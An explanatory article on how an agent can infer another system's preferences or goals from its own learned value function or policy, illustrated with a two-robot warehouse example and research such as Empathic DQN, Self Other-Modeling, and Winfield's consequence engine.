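# Inferring another system's preferences from a model trained on a similar system

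## What the problem is and when it arises

Two delivery robots of the same make, A and B, work in the same warehouse. Each has to carry a parcel across the building, either up a short, steep ramp or along a longer, level aisle. The ramp is too narrow for two robots, so A needs to predict B's route before choosing its own. B's choice depends on a way of evaluating situations that it learned in training, which is stored in B as a large set of numbers that A cannot read. But A learned its own way of evaluating situations through similar training, so it can apply that to B's situation and treat the result as a guess about B's evaluation.

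This is an example of inferring another system's preferences from a model trained on a similar system. The *target system*, here B, is the one whose preferences are being inferred and whose internals cannot be inspected. The *source system* is the similar one that supplies the learned model. Here A is both the source and the robot making the prediction, but it could also use a model from a third robot of the same make.

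*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) presents a recent version of the problem, for agents that learn from numerical rewards. One agent can see what another does and what happens next, but not the reward the other receives, so it fits a model of its own reward to its own experience and applies that model to the other agent's moves. The calculation looks the same whether or not the two agents have the same reward function. If they do, the output estimates the reward the other agent received. Otherwise, it is only the reward the first agent would have assigned to the same move.

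### The two robots in numbers

Suppose either robot gains 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 point for each step, and loses *w* points for each unit of battery drain. The ramp takes 5 steps and drains 2 units. The aisle takes 9 steps and drains 1.

| Route | Steps | Battery units | Total score | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 5 | 2 | 10 − 5 − 2w = 5 − 2w | 1 | −5 |
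| Aisle | 9 | 1 | 10 − 9 − w = 1 − w | −1 | −4 |

A has w = 2, so it scores the ramp at 1 and the aisle at −1 and takes the ramp. A does not know B's w. The ramp beats the aisle by 4 − w points, so B will take the ramp if its w is below 4 and the aisle if it is above 4. Both robots must deliver their orders, so a route with a negative score is still an option. A's guess that B will take the ramp can be right even if their w values differ. If B has w = 3.5, it weighs battery drain far more heavily than A does but still takes the ramp. If B has w = 5, it takes the aisle and A's prediction is wrong.

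A *reward function* gives the number that a system receives for each state and action, and so defines what training pushes the system to pursue. The robots gain 10 points on delivery and lose 1 point per step and w points per unit of battery. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a situation. Researchers write it Q(s,a) when it scores an action *a* in a state *s*. At the junction where the routes part, A's value function gives Q(junction, ramp) = 1 and Q(junction, aisle) = −1. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and the robots' policy is to take whichever action has the higher Q. "Preferences" is shorthand for the ranking of outcomes that a reward function produces.

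Two robots with the same reward function can assign different values to the same route. If B's motor had worn, so that the ramp drained 4 units instead of 2, B could have exactly A's reward function, with w = 2, and still score the ramp at 10 − 5 − 8 = −3. That is below the aisle's −1, so B would take a different route from A.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A would watch B's trips and work out which values of w fit them. From one trip up the ramp, A can infer only that w is probably below 4, which raises the question of *identifiability*, or whether the available observations could single out the true reward function at all. A's *prior* is whatever it assumes about B before B has moved. The strictest prior is that B's w is exactly 2. In practice A then uses its own value function unchanged as B's, which is *projection*. A looser prior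 might put B's w around 2 and let B's behaviour shift the estimate. A could take that looser prior from a *fleet*, a group of systems that one maker built or trained in the same way, if someone had measured how much w varies across it. A *preference mismatch* is any difference between the preferences A assumes for B and those B has.

### Why B's model may be out of reach

Being made in the same factory as B does not give A access to B's model. Suppose the factory sold the two robots to courier firms that share a loading hall. Each firm kept training its robot on its own routes and orders, so the robot's model now contains commercial knowledge that the firm will not share with a competitor. If a robot has worked in a hospital or a private home, the obstacle is privacy, because its model may contain traces of the habits of the people around it.

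Even if the owner is willing to share B's learned value function, A may be unable to use it. The function is usually a neural network, and its parameters are usable only with that network's exact input format and layer structure. A change of camera between two production batches can be enough to make B's file useless to A. B could instead score situations that A describes, but this requires a live connection and a common way of describing situations, and the robots often have neither. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) single out the absence of coordination and communication protocols as the condition in which effective collaboration depends on modelling the other agent.

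B may also have a reason to mislead. Suppose the loading hall gives the ramp to whichever robot would lose more by going round, where the loss is 4 − w points. If B has w = 3, it would lose 1 point, while A, with w = 2, would lose 2, so A should get the ramp. But if B reports w = 0, it claims a loss of 4 and gets the ramp. A buyer in a negotiation has the same kind of reason to mislead, because if it reveals the highest price it would accept, it can expect to pay that price. Learning an opponent's preferences is a major line of research on automated negotiators, according to Albrecht and Stone, and some of these programs infer the preferences from the opponent's bids.

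Where no such obstacle exists, A should read B's model directly. A can do this if both systems have the same owner and software version and the network between them works. Borrowing is for cases where A knows enough about B's origin for a likeness to be plausible but has too little access to B to check it.

### Reading, being told, and watching

Reading B's value function would give A a score for every route in every situation, including situations B has never encountered. Having B send only its route or the single number w requires less communication, but A then has to trust the message. Watching B requires neither access to its value function nor trust in its messages, and an experiment at Columbia University gives an idea of how much A can learn this way.

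Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, put a small robot in a playpen and programmed it to drive to green circles that stood for food in one of four ways: in a straight line, with one bend, in a zigzag, or in a straight line only if no red obstacle hid the circle from it. The observer was a neural network that received only 64-by-64-pixel images from an overhead camera, without labels, coordinates or motor commands. It produced a picture of how the scene would end, with the robot's path as a dark smear and the eaten circle gone.

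The researchers recorded 2,400 pairs of images and kept a fifth of them for testing. They counted a prediction as correct if it placed the robot within one robot-diameter of its real position, and the observer was correct 98.5% of the time on average across the four behaviours. Evarts (2021) summarised this result in the university's press release, *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot*, writing that after watching its partner for two hours, the observer could predict the partner's goal and path 98 times out of 100.

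That score is impressive for a system that started with no knowledge of its partner, but the task was narrower than the press release implies. For three of the four behaviours, the input image already showed the first half of the path. The researchers excluded the 6.65% of cases that the scoring software could not score. They also chose not to ask whether the observer could identify the robot's goal. The robot followed hard-coded rules, so it had no learned value function to recover.

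An observer that learns only from watching another system can miss part of the rule that system follows. Chen and colleagues programmed a robot to go to the nearest circle it could see, and trained an observer only on scenes in which the nearest circle was in plain view. The observer was right 97.3% of the time on new scenes of that kind, but only 56.82% of the time when an obstacle hid the nearest circle from the robot. After the researchers trained the observer on an even mix of both kinds of scene, it reached 100% on the obscured scenes and 98.21% on the others. The first observer had learned that the robot went to the nearest circle, but it needed examples with hidden circles to learn that the robot also had to see the circle. An observer that itself ran the rule "go to the nearest circle in view" would have had that condition from the start, provided that it could work out what the robot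 could see.

A model can also predict an agent's behavior accurately without identifying its preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a route-choice problem in which the method has to recover how an agent weighs several values against one another. The learned policy chose the same routes as the original from every starting point, except where routes tied, but in some cases the recovered weights differed from the original ones. That may not matter for A, which only has to keep off the ramp at the right moment, but it would matter if A had to help B in a building where neither had worked before.

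### What borrowing saves and what it adds

With a borrowed model, A can predict B's first trip without having observed B, because A's own training covered the whole warehouse, including areas where nobody has watched B. An observer with no model to start from has to wait until B passes the junction, and then until it passes again with a heavier parcel or a lower battery.

Learning a new model from scratch can take many observations, which an agent may not have the time or opportunity to collect. Albrecht and Stone give this as the motive for a family of methods called type-based reasoning. The agent keeps a list of models, or *types*, some of them learned from earlier partners, and looks for the one that best fits the current partner. It starts with a prior over the list and updates it after each action it sees, according to how well each type predicted that action. If the partner's true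 type, or one close to it, is on the list, a few observations are often enough to find it. Projection is the extreme case, in which the list has only one entry.

In exchange, A has to assume that B is similar to something it already has a model of. If the list of candidate types is wrong, type-based reasoning can produce wrong predictions, and Albrecht and Stone add that, less obviously, the agent cannot detect the error from its beliefs. In the example of the two robots, suppose A considers three equally likely possibilities for B, w = 1, 2 or 3. Suppose also that robots sometimes make mistakes, choosing the ramp over the aisle with odds of e^(4−w) to 1, so their choice is nearly random when the two routes are almost equally good. The real B has w = 5 and happens to take the aisle five times in a row. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate by how well it predicted those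 trips, and A ends up about 98% confident that w = 3, because the other two candidates predicted the trips even worse. Under w = 3, the ramp still has a 73% chance of being chosen on the sixth trip, so A has become more confident while still predicting the wrong route.

The similarity need not be perfect. One type-based planner in the survey, which Barrett and colleagues tested in 2011 on a grid-world pursuit game, could perform well even when its list lacked its partners' true types, as long as it included sufficiently similar ones. The two robots are similar enough exactly when B's w is on the same side of 4 as A's. Real systems seldom have such a clear threshold, and although a shared factory is evidence of similarity, someone has to measure how strong that evidence is.

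### Agent modelling and the simulation theory of mind

The field that covers this is *agent modelling*. Its older name, opponent modelling, dates from early work on competitive games such as chess. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes in part of the observed history of interaction and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal or the class of behaviour it belongs to. One of the earliest examples, fictitious play (1951), counts how often the other player has made each move.

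Counting moves is of little use for predicting what an agent will do in situations that have not come up yet. To address this, *utility reconstruction* (the survey's term) assumes that the other agent maximises some unknown utility function and tries to infer that function from its actions. In the 1990s Carmel and Markovitch did this for games such as checkers. They treated the opponent's evaluation of a position as a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights until the model best explained the opponent's moves. Borrowing a value function from a similar system also aims to infer the other agent's preferences, but it reuses an existing model, as type-based reasoning does.

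More recent work mostly uses a different approach. According to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), researchers usually give an agent a dedicated neural-network module trained to represent the other agents. The paper contrasts this with the method of Raileanu and colleagues, whose agent keeps no separate model of the others and infers their goals with its own current policy.

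The idea of using oneself as the model comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently challenged the dominant account of how people understand one another. That account, called the theory-theory, holds that people apply an unspoken psychological theory with laws that link beliefs and desires to actions. Gordon and Heal proposed that people use their own minds instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains the proposal with a game of chess. I can predict my opponent's next move without general knowledge of how chess players think. I imagine having her position and aims, decide what I would do without acting on it, and attribute that decision to her.

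Alvin Goldman, another early defender of the view, gave two conditions in 1989 for such a simulation to be correct (quoted in Davies 1994, *The Mental Simulation Debate*). The process that drives the simulation must be the same as the process that drives the target, or relevantly similar to it, and the two must start from the same or relevantly similar states. Goldman added that the person simulating need not know how the process works. This makes the idea attractive for machines with learned models, because A can run its neural network on B's situation even if nobody can explain the network.

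Gordon had already warned that predicting someone with a different mind requires adjusting for relevant differences, and he later called simulation without this adjustment "total projection." Total projection is often good enough. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as the default and gives the example of two people who have both heard the siren for an approaching tornado. Neither has to imagine being in the other's place because they are both in the same situation.

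Psychologists found a case in which this kind of inference fails. In an experiment that Davies describes, children watch a puppet called Maxi put his chocolate in a box and go out to play. His mother then moves it to a cupboard. When asked where Maxi will look, five-year-olds point to the box, but three- to four-year-olds point to the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. The hidden-circle scene in the Columbia playpen is a version of this test.

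Roboticists have used both accounts. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* distinguishes its own robots from systems that learn the rules behind another agent's behaviour by observing it, and classes those systems as theory-theory. By that standard, the Columbia observer is also theory-theory, while robot A is a simulator because it uses its own value function to model B.

A differs from the chess player in one important respect. In the philosophers' account, I can use my opponent's goals as an input to my own decision-making and set my own goals aside. But A's aversion to battery drain is part of its value function, which was fixed by training. Unless A's designers gave it some way to vary w, A cannot run that function on B's situation without also giving B A's w of 2.

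## Applying one's own value function to the other system

To apply its value function to B, A has to work out how the warehouse looks from B's position, then run the value function on that view to get a score. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) presents a learning agent that does this at every training step, and the result influences its behavior.

Empathic DQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q(s,a) from experience. It is meant to prevent harms that the designer did not think to penalise. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for cleaning a room may forget to penalise it for running into the cat, and no designer can list every such harm in advance. But if the robot has learned from its own collisions that they are bad for it, it could start by assuming that they are bad for the cat too.

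### Swapping places

An Empathic DQN agent trains two networks. Q learns from the agent's own rewards alone. Q_emp also takes the other agent into account, and apart from some random exploration the agent picks whichever action Q_emp scores highest. After each action, the agent does the following:

1. It observes its own reward *r* and the new state *s′*, and updates Q as an ordinary DQN would.
2. It locates the other agent and constructs a state *s′swap* in which the two have changed places.
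3. It scores *s′swap* with Q, using the score of the best action available there.
4. It mixes that score with its own prospects and adjusts Q_emp towards the mixture.

The mixture is the training target:

target for Q_emp(s,a) = β × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)] + (1 − β) × γ × max Q(s′swap,a′)

The term in square brackets is the usual DQN estimate of the action's value to the agent itself. It adds the reward *r* to the score of the best next action *a′* in the new state, multiplied by the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) because it lies in the future. The last term is the same kind of score for the swapped state. The selfishness weight β sets how much each of the two counts toward the target. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it pursues only what it takes to be the other's interest.

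Suppose a robot can either drive on and knock out a cat or wait for it to pass. With invented numbers, driving on is worth 10 to the robot and the swapped state scores 0, while waiting is worth 9 and the swapped state scores 8. A fully selfish robot drives on. At β = 0.5, driving on scores 5 and waiting scores 8.5, so the robot waits. It waits at any β below about 0.89.

The last term has no *r* in it because the agent never sees the other's reward. Taking the maximum over *a′* also assumes that, from the swapped state onward, the other would act as well as the agent itself could, so the agent projects its own skill along with its preferences.

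β has no effect on how accurate the projected score is. It only sets how much the agent cares about it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents* gives a reason to keep the two apart: in a repeated game, *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found that better inference about the opponent made cooperation only modestly easier and did not replace giving weight to the opponent's payoff. The reverse also holds. An agent can behave considerately on the basis of a poor guess, so a fall in harm is weak evidence that the guess was right.

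### A cat and nine batteries

Bussmann and colleagues tried the method in two gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, a robot shares the room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step in which it stays operative. When the two collide, the one that was above or to the right of the other harms it. An injured cat leaves the room. The episode ends when the robot is damaged or after 500 steps.

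The researchers compared several values of β with two baselines, an ordinary DQN and a DQN with a hand-written penalty of 100 points for harming the cat, and ran each method five times. Robots with a lower β, which makes them less selfish, harmed the cat less often. So did the robot with the penalty, but the Empathic DQN robots didn't need a hand-written rule about cats. The less selfish robots learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps during much of training, because the cat is the only danger in the room and a robot that gets rid of it early survives more easily afterwards. They did eventually learn to survive without harming the cat.

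In the other game, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. An agent's first battery is worth 1 point, the next 0.9, the next 0.8, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 points and leaves the human with nothing. If it takes five and the human takes four, they earn 4.0 and 3.4, for a total of 7.4. The swap lets the robot detect that sharing earns more in total, because in the human's place it would have fewer batteries and the next one would be worth more.

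Bussmann and colleagues measured fairness as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both totals, so an equal split scores 1 and a robot that takes everything scores 0. The baselines were again an ordinary DQN and a DQN with a hand-made correction, which this time multiplied its reward by the current fairness score. Over five runs of each method, robots with a lower β collected fewer batteries. Fairness was highest at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25 the robot held back too much and ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

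Neither game could have exposed a wrong inference about preferences. The cat moved at random and had no preferences. The human also moved at random, and the researchers gave it the same declining battery values as the robot, so the fairness score assumed the same similarity between human and robot that projection does. The experiments do show that, when the two are similar, a network trained only on the robot's own rewards can produce a useful signal about another agent's situation.

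The swap was the other weak point. Bussmann and colleagues programmed it by hand, and it required the cat's exact position even when the cat was outside the 5-by-5 patch the robot could see. They call this requirement onerous and suggest that a future robot could use object detection to find the other agent and a learned model of the world to picture the swap. Even a perfect swap can put the robot somewhere it has never been, where Q has not been trained. To address this, they suggest rewarding the robot for visiting the places where it sees others.

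### Rescues that need a detour

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method in a gridworld where helping lowers the agent's own reward. The gridworld is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step, and gets nothing for a rescue. If it enters a vat itself, it stays trapped until the episode ends, so it can learn from its own experience what being trapped is like.

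Over six runs, the Empathic DQN agent did well when the occupied vat was close to the shortest path to the goal, and badly when a rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that the agent's empathy is not strong enough, but a more specific reason may be the training target, which includes the other's situation only one step after the action and values everything later by the agent's own interests. Moving from three squares away from the vat to two doesn't raise the target, because the person inside is still trapped and the selfish Q gives no credit for a future rescue. On that reading, the failure comes from how the method plans, and would occur even if agent and prisoner had identical preferences.

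Adding the projected benefit to the agent's reward avoids this, since ordinary training then passes the benefit back through all the steps that led to it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, in which agents judge one another's moves by their own reward models, does this in one of its methods. The researchers tested the method on three games, with eight training runs that played no part in tuning. In one game, Escape Room, at least three of five agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to everyone standing at it. Selfish learners never pull the lever. The projecting agents had learned from their own exits that the door gives 10 points, and the best of them reached the maximum joint score of 17, the same as agents that could read the others' true rewards.

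The results elsewhere were mixed. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow, the best projecting agents earned 416 points together, compared with 744 for the best agents with access to true rewards and 211 for selfish ones. The game has a beam that takes 50 points from its victim, and this penalty dominated what the reward model learned. So a projected reward can be wrong even when everyone has the same reward function, because the agent has learned its own rewards badly.

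The same experiments also tested projecting values separately from projecting rewards. In Clean Up, agents must clean a river, which earns them no reward, so that apples keep growing. An agent that has just cleaned seems badly off if only its past rewards are counted, although apples are about to appear in front of it. The researchers let each agent apply its own value function to the other's next observation, and this helped agents that disliked unequal outcomes when they could see the whole map. When the researchers cut every agent's view to a 15-by-15 window, those agents stopped cooperating, even though their reward estimates were as accurate as before. The value function caused the failure, since removing it partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents that received the true rewards ruined their cooperation too.

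That makes sense, because an agent projecting a reward only has to recognise an event, such as eating an apple, while an agent projecting a value has to judge everything that might follow from the other's position, including parts of the map it may never have seen from there. A has to project a value to predict B's route, which is the more demanding calculation.

### Winfield's self-simulating robots

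A robot can also project itself onto another by running a simulation instead of using a learned value function. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues gave a robot an internal simulator, which they call a *consequence engine*, containing a model of the robot and its current surroundings. For each of the robot's possible next actions, the engine predicts what would happen to the robot and to others nearby, then passes its recommendations to the controller. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* brings together five uses of the engine. The engine always simulates the robot that carries it, but it can represent the other robot either as a copy of that robot or as an object that keeps its current speed and direction unless something is in the way.

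| Experiment | What the robot has to do | Model of the other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Get past five robots that move at random | Simple motion |
| Pedestrian | Pass one oncoming robot with the same engine | Simple motion |
| Ethical robot | Stop another robot from driving into danger | Simple motion |
| Imitation | Work out another robot's goal and copy it | Self-model |
| Storytelling | Replay a sequence of actions that another robot narrates | Self-model |

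Storytelling was still an unbuilt proposal, which Winfield calls a thought experiment on his blog. Imitation is therefore the only one of the five in which a working robot used its model of itself to understand another.

A simple model of motion was enough to avoid collisions. Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) reports 88 simulated and 54 real runs of the corridor experiment, with and without the engine. A robot that merely reacted to obstacles had another robot inside its safety radius for about 20% of the run on average. With the engine, that fell to zero, though the robot took slightly longer and travelled slightly farther. Winfield points out that people do much the same in a crowded corridor, tracking which way strangers are walking and ignoring what they want.

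In the pedestrian experiment, two robots with the same engine approached each other, and each expected the other to carry straight on. This shortcut sometimes failed because both robots turned the same way at the same moment and had to turn again. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) reports that this happened in between one in ten and one in five simulated trials. Each robot could have used its own engine as an excellent model of the other, but that would have created another problem. A full copy of the other robot's engine contains a model of the first robot, which would in turn need a model of the second, so the designers would have to cut the chain off somewhere.

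In the imitation experiment, one robot watched another drive to a spot and then had to achieve the same goal. The observer used its engine to work out how it would reach various possible goals, and compared those paths with the one it had seen. If the demonstrator had to go around an obstacle, the observer inferred that the goal was just to reach the end point, since it would have made the same detour to get there, and drove straight to it. If the demonstrator made a detour although the direct path was open, the observer took the detour to be part of the goal and copied it.

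This is a more limited projection than Empathic DQN's. The observer assumed that the other robot moved and planned as it did, but made no assumption about its goal. The assumption about movement was safe because all the robots in these experiments had the same architecture. Winfield's paper warns against assuming that a robot that can predict itself can predict any other agent.

### A language model in its partner's place

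Bussmann and colleagues had to build the swap by hand, but it takes almost no work in a conversation. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) proposes giving language models a motive of kindness, which he defines as maximising the reward of the person they are talking to. The model has no access to that person's reward function, so he has it use its own. He assumes that the two reward functions are approximately the same and that the model's policy approximately predicts what the person will do.

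In training, the model would answer a message and then write the partner's next reply itself. It would then swap the name labels in the transcript, so that the partner's messages appear as its own, and calculate the reward it would have received in that position. Training would push the model towards answers that make this reward high. Both sides can see the whole conversation, so swapping the names exchanges their positions exactly, and the model doesn't have to guess what the other side can see.

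But the model's own reward is an odd one to attribute to a person. Part of it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on human judgements of its output. The scheme would therefore measure how well the person is doing partly by how good their predicted reply would be as an assistant's answer, even though someone who came for comfort or a train time is not trying to write a good answer.

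Hewson reports no experiment. He acknowledges that his scheme assumes people share the model's goals, which he says "will be far from the truth" whatever motives the designers give the model. He also expects training on human feedback to make the model worse at taking the partner's role, and notes that the scheme ignores third parties whom the partner might ask the model to harm. His proposed remedy would give up projection altogether and instead learn the partner's policy and reward from the partner's behaviour, using parameters as separate as possible from those behind the model's own behaviour.

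Two robots from the same factory are plausibly alike, but it is hard to put one in the other's place. Putting a language model in a person's place is trivial, so the difficulty there is instead that the two are not plausibly alike.

### When the two robots differ

Suppose B loses w = 6 points per unit of battery drain, and A still has w = 2. A scores B's options with its own w, giving the ramp 1 and the aisle −1, and predicts that B will take the ramp. B scores the ramp at 5 − 12 = −7 and the aisle at 1 − 6 = −5, so it takes the aisle.

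A made no mistake in its calculation. It had B's correct location, its swap was exact, and its value function was correct for A. More training in the warehouse would increase A's confidence in its own scores without bringing them closer to B's.

The error also does more harm if A gives weight to B's score. Suppose A weighs its own score by β and B's projected score by 1 − β. If A takes the ramp and B takes the aisle, the total is β × 1 + (1 − β) × (−1), or 2β − 1. If A leaves the ramp to B, the total is 1 − 2β. A therefore gives way whenever β is below 0.5. It takes the aisle and scores −1 instead of 1. B, which prefers the aisle, takes it too and scores −5 whatever A does, so A has lost 2 points without benefiting B. If A had counted only its own score, it would have taken the ramp, and both robots would have got the route they preferred.

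*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tests unequal preferences in Clean Up, where two of the five agents got 2 points per apple and the rest got 1. Projection did well by the researchers' measures. At a similar total return, the projecting agents shared more evenly than agents that could see the true rewards, and their poorest member was better off. But no group of agents, even with access to the true rewards, left more apples for those who valued them more. Because knowing the others' preferences made no difference to this, the test could not show how much harm it does to get them wrong, and the researchers leave the question open. The mismatch was also mild, because every agent still wanted apples, just as a B with w = 3 still prefers the ramp.

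### Which rewards carry over

Bussmann and colleagues claim only that some rewards carry over from one agent to another. Their strongest example is physical harm: if a robot learns that a fall from a height damages it, the fall would probably harm most other agents with bodies too. Tastes carry over poorly, since two people can disagree about whether a dish is delicious or disgusting. So do rewards specific to one machine's task. A robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into the wall, but that reward should not be applied to a cat.

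In the warehouse, A can again most safely project its value for damage onto B, because the robots have the same chassis and a fall from the ramp would break either of them. The 10 points for a delivery need some adjustment. If A swaps only their positions, it will imagine being at B's junction with its own parcel and predict that B will go to A's customer. A must also substitute B's order for its own. EMOTE, a method for agents with differing goals, learns a translation of this kind.

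Battery drain depends on both the robot's body and the task. Identical motors use the same amount of charge on the ramp, so A can safely assume that the other robot will also use 2 units. But the owner decides how much weight, w, to give each unit. A firm with few chargers might set w at 6 while a firm with many sets it at 2, and A could not infer this difference from the robots' bodies.

A more careful approach could be to project only negative rewards. Bussmann and colleagues mention this as a version of the "silver rule", which says not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself. It would not have helped A, because the robots disagree about battery drain, which is a negative reward. Without the 10 points for delivery, A scores the ramp at −9 and the aisle at −11, so it still predicts the ramp.

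A more promising suggestion of theirs is to give the agent more detail about its rewards than a single number, so that it can tell physical harm from task rewards. A's value function returns 1 for the ramp but does not record that this total consists of 10 for the delivery, minus 5 for the steps and minus 4 for the battery. If A kept the parts separate, it could reuse the steps and the battery drain and try other values of w for B. It would still need evidence about which value to use and some protection against acting on a wrong one.

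Tong and colleagues remove the agent's own task from the value it projects onto the other system. Their agent generates a set of random reward functions and learns from its own movements how well it could do under each. It then scores an action by how much the action changes the other's prospects, averaged over the set. A person in a vat can reach almost nothing, so getting out is an improvement under nearly any reward function. In the four gridworlds with a trapped person, the agent rescued the person in at least 99.5% of its final training episodes, including those that required a detour. Some of the improvement over Empathic DQN may have come from planning, because Tong and colleagues also added the score to the agent's reward, which let training carry its effect back to actions many steps earlier.

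With such values, A could tell that B is worse off when jammed in a doorway, whatever B's w may be. These values would be little help at the junction, because both routes leave B free to move and its choice depends on what B in particular is trying to save.

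## Using one's own policy to infer what the other is pursuing

A cannot tell from its own value function what B is trying to save, but it can still use their similarity. If B wants to reach the loading dock, it probably drives there much as A would, because the two learned to drive in the same way. So A can keep its own way of choosing actions, treat B's goal as unknown, and search for the goal that would have made A do what B just did. Direct projection skips this search and assumes that B has A's goal.

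In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built this search into a learning agent. The guiding question of their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), is "what would be my goal if I had acted as the other player had?"

### A policy that takes a goal as input

SOM depends on a policy that can pursue more than one goal. Its neural network takes three inputs: the state of the game from the agent's position, the agent's own goal, and the agent's current guess at the other player's goal. It outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of how good the situation is. In each episode the game gives the agent a random goal from a fixed list, so the network is trained to pursue every goal on it.

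To model the other player, the agent runs a second copy of the network, with the same parameters but with the inputs exchanged. The state is now the one from the other player's position, and the guessed goal goes where the agent's own goal would normally go. The guess starts out spread evenly over the list. After each of the other player's moves, the agent does the following:

1. It checks how probable the copy made the move that the other player has just taken.
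2. It adjusts the guessed goal to make that move more probable, and leaves the network's parameters alone. It repeats the adjustment several times, usually ten.
3. It gives the most likely goal to its own policy and chooses its next action.

The adjustment uses gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's parameters, but here it changes an input.

Both players see the whole board, so exchanging the inputs only requires changing the marking of who stands where. The exchange also makes the agent model the other player as if that player had already worked out the agent's goal, because the copy receives the agent's true goal where the network expects a guess. In the games, the other player may still be guessing.

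The players train separate networks with no shared parameters, so the similarity SOM relies on comes from learning the same game.

### Coins, recipes and doors

Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with three agents that made no explicit estimate of the other player's goal. One had no model of the other player, one had an extra output that predicted the other player's next action, and one used a separate network for that prediction. A fourth agent received the other player's true goal, which gave an upper limit on SOM's performance. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds.

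In the Coin game, two players share a grid with four coins of each of three colours, and each player has a secret goal colour. Both receive the same score, which is calculated by squaring the number of coins they collect between them in each colour, adding the squares for the two goal colours and subtracting the square for the third. Three coins in each goal colour score 18, but also collecting three of the third colour would cut that to 9. SOM scored higher than all three agents without a goal estimate. Those agents collected as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's colour, even though two of them could predict the partner's next action about half the time. SOM agents collected clearly more of their partner's colour, though still fewer than of their own.

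In the competitive Recipe game, each player needs certain items to complete a secret recipe, but there are only enough items for one player to finish. SOM won about 75–80% of its games against the three agents without a goal estimate, and those agents won about 15–20%. SOM lost by a large margin to the agent that knew its opponent's goal.

In the Door game, one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal, so the player at the switch has to work out which door the other needs. SOM did better than the three agents on average, but its lead was smaller. An agent can use its own policy to model someone walking to a door only after it has learned to walk to one itself, and here it had to learn both roles.

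Across the three games, SOM agents identified the other's goal and kept the correct estimate to the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the Coin and Recipe games, 80% of these identifications came within the first five steps.

These are good results for a method that adds no parameters to the agent's network, but they don't isolate the benefit of using one's own policy. SOM also had the list of possible goals, and the three weaker agents did not use such a list to interpret the other's moves. A separate network trained to pick the other's goal from the same list would have been a fairer comparison.

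### One turn north, then another

A small example shows how moves become evidence about goals. Suppose B could be heading for the loading dock (goal 1) or the packing station (goal 2), and can turn north or east at each crossing. A runs its own policy with each goal in turn. It finds that it would turn north with probability 0.8 under goal 1 and 0.3 under goal 2. A starts with even odds, although records from many similar robots could give it a better starting point. B then turns north, and Bayes' rule gives:

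P(goal 1 | north) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

If B turns north again at the next crossing, the probability of goal 1 rises to 0.88. Each turn north multiplies the odds on goal 1 by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, while each turn east divides them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a general version of this calculation. It gives each action a probability based on how efficient the best plan starting with that action is, so actions that begin more efficient plans are more likely. It then infers the agent's goal and beliefs from the observed actions. Inferring beliefs matters when the agent cannot see everything.

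Like Bayes' rule, SOM's adjustments favour goals that make the observed moves more probable, but SOM does not apply the rule exactly. One difference is that it passes only the top goal to the policy that chooses the agent's next action, so the policy responds the same way whether that goal has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. *WoRD* (2026), a method for recognising where a moving agent is heading, addresses this weakness. Paths to different goals can share a long first stretch, so an observer should keep several goals open during that stretch. Settling on one too early is overconfident even if that goal turns out to be correct.

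### When the true goal is missing from the list

Suppose B is going to a repair bench that isn't on A's list of goals, and turns north at half of the crossings. After twenty crossings, with ten turns north and ten east, A gives goal 2 a probability of 94%. Neither listed goal fits well, but goal 2 fits better, and the two probabilities have to add up to 1. More observation makes the error worse, because every further pair of turns, one north and one east, shifts the odds towards goal 2.

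This is the same failure as in the earlier example with three wrong values of w, and it affects much of the field. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a closed, known set of candidate goals as standard in much of the work on goal recognition, and uses one itself.

A could notice the problem by checking how well the best-fitting goal predicts B's moves, instead of only comparing the goals with each other. Under goal 2, B should turn north about six times in twenty, and would turn north ten times or more on only about 5% of such trips.

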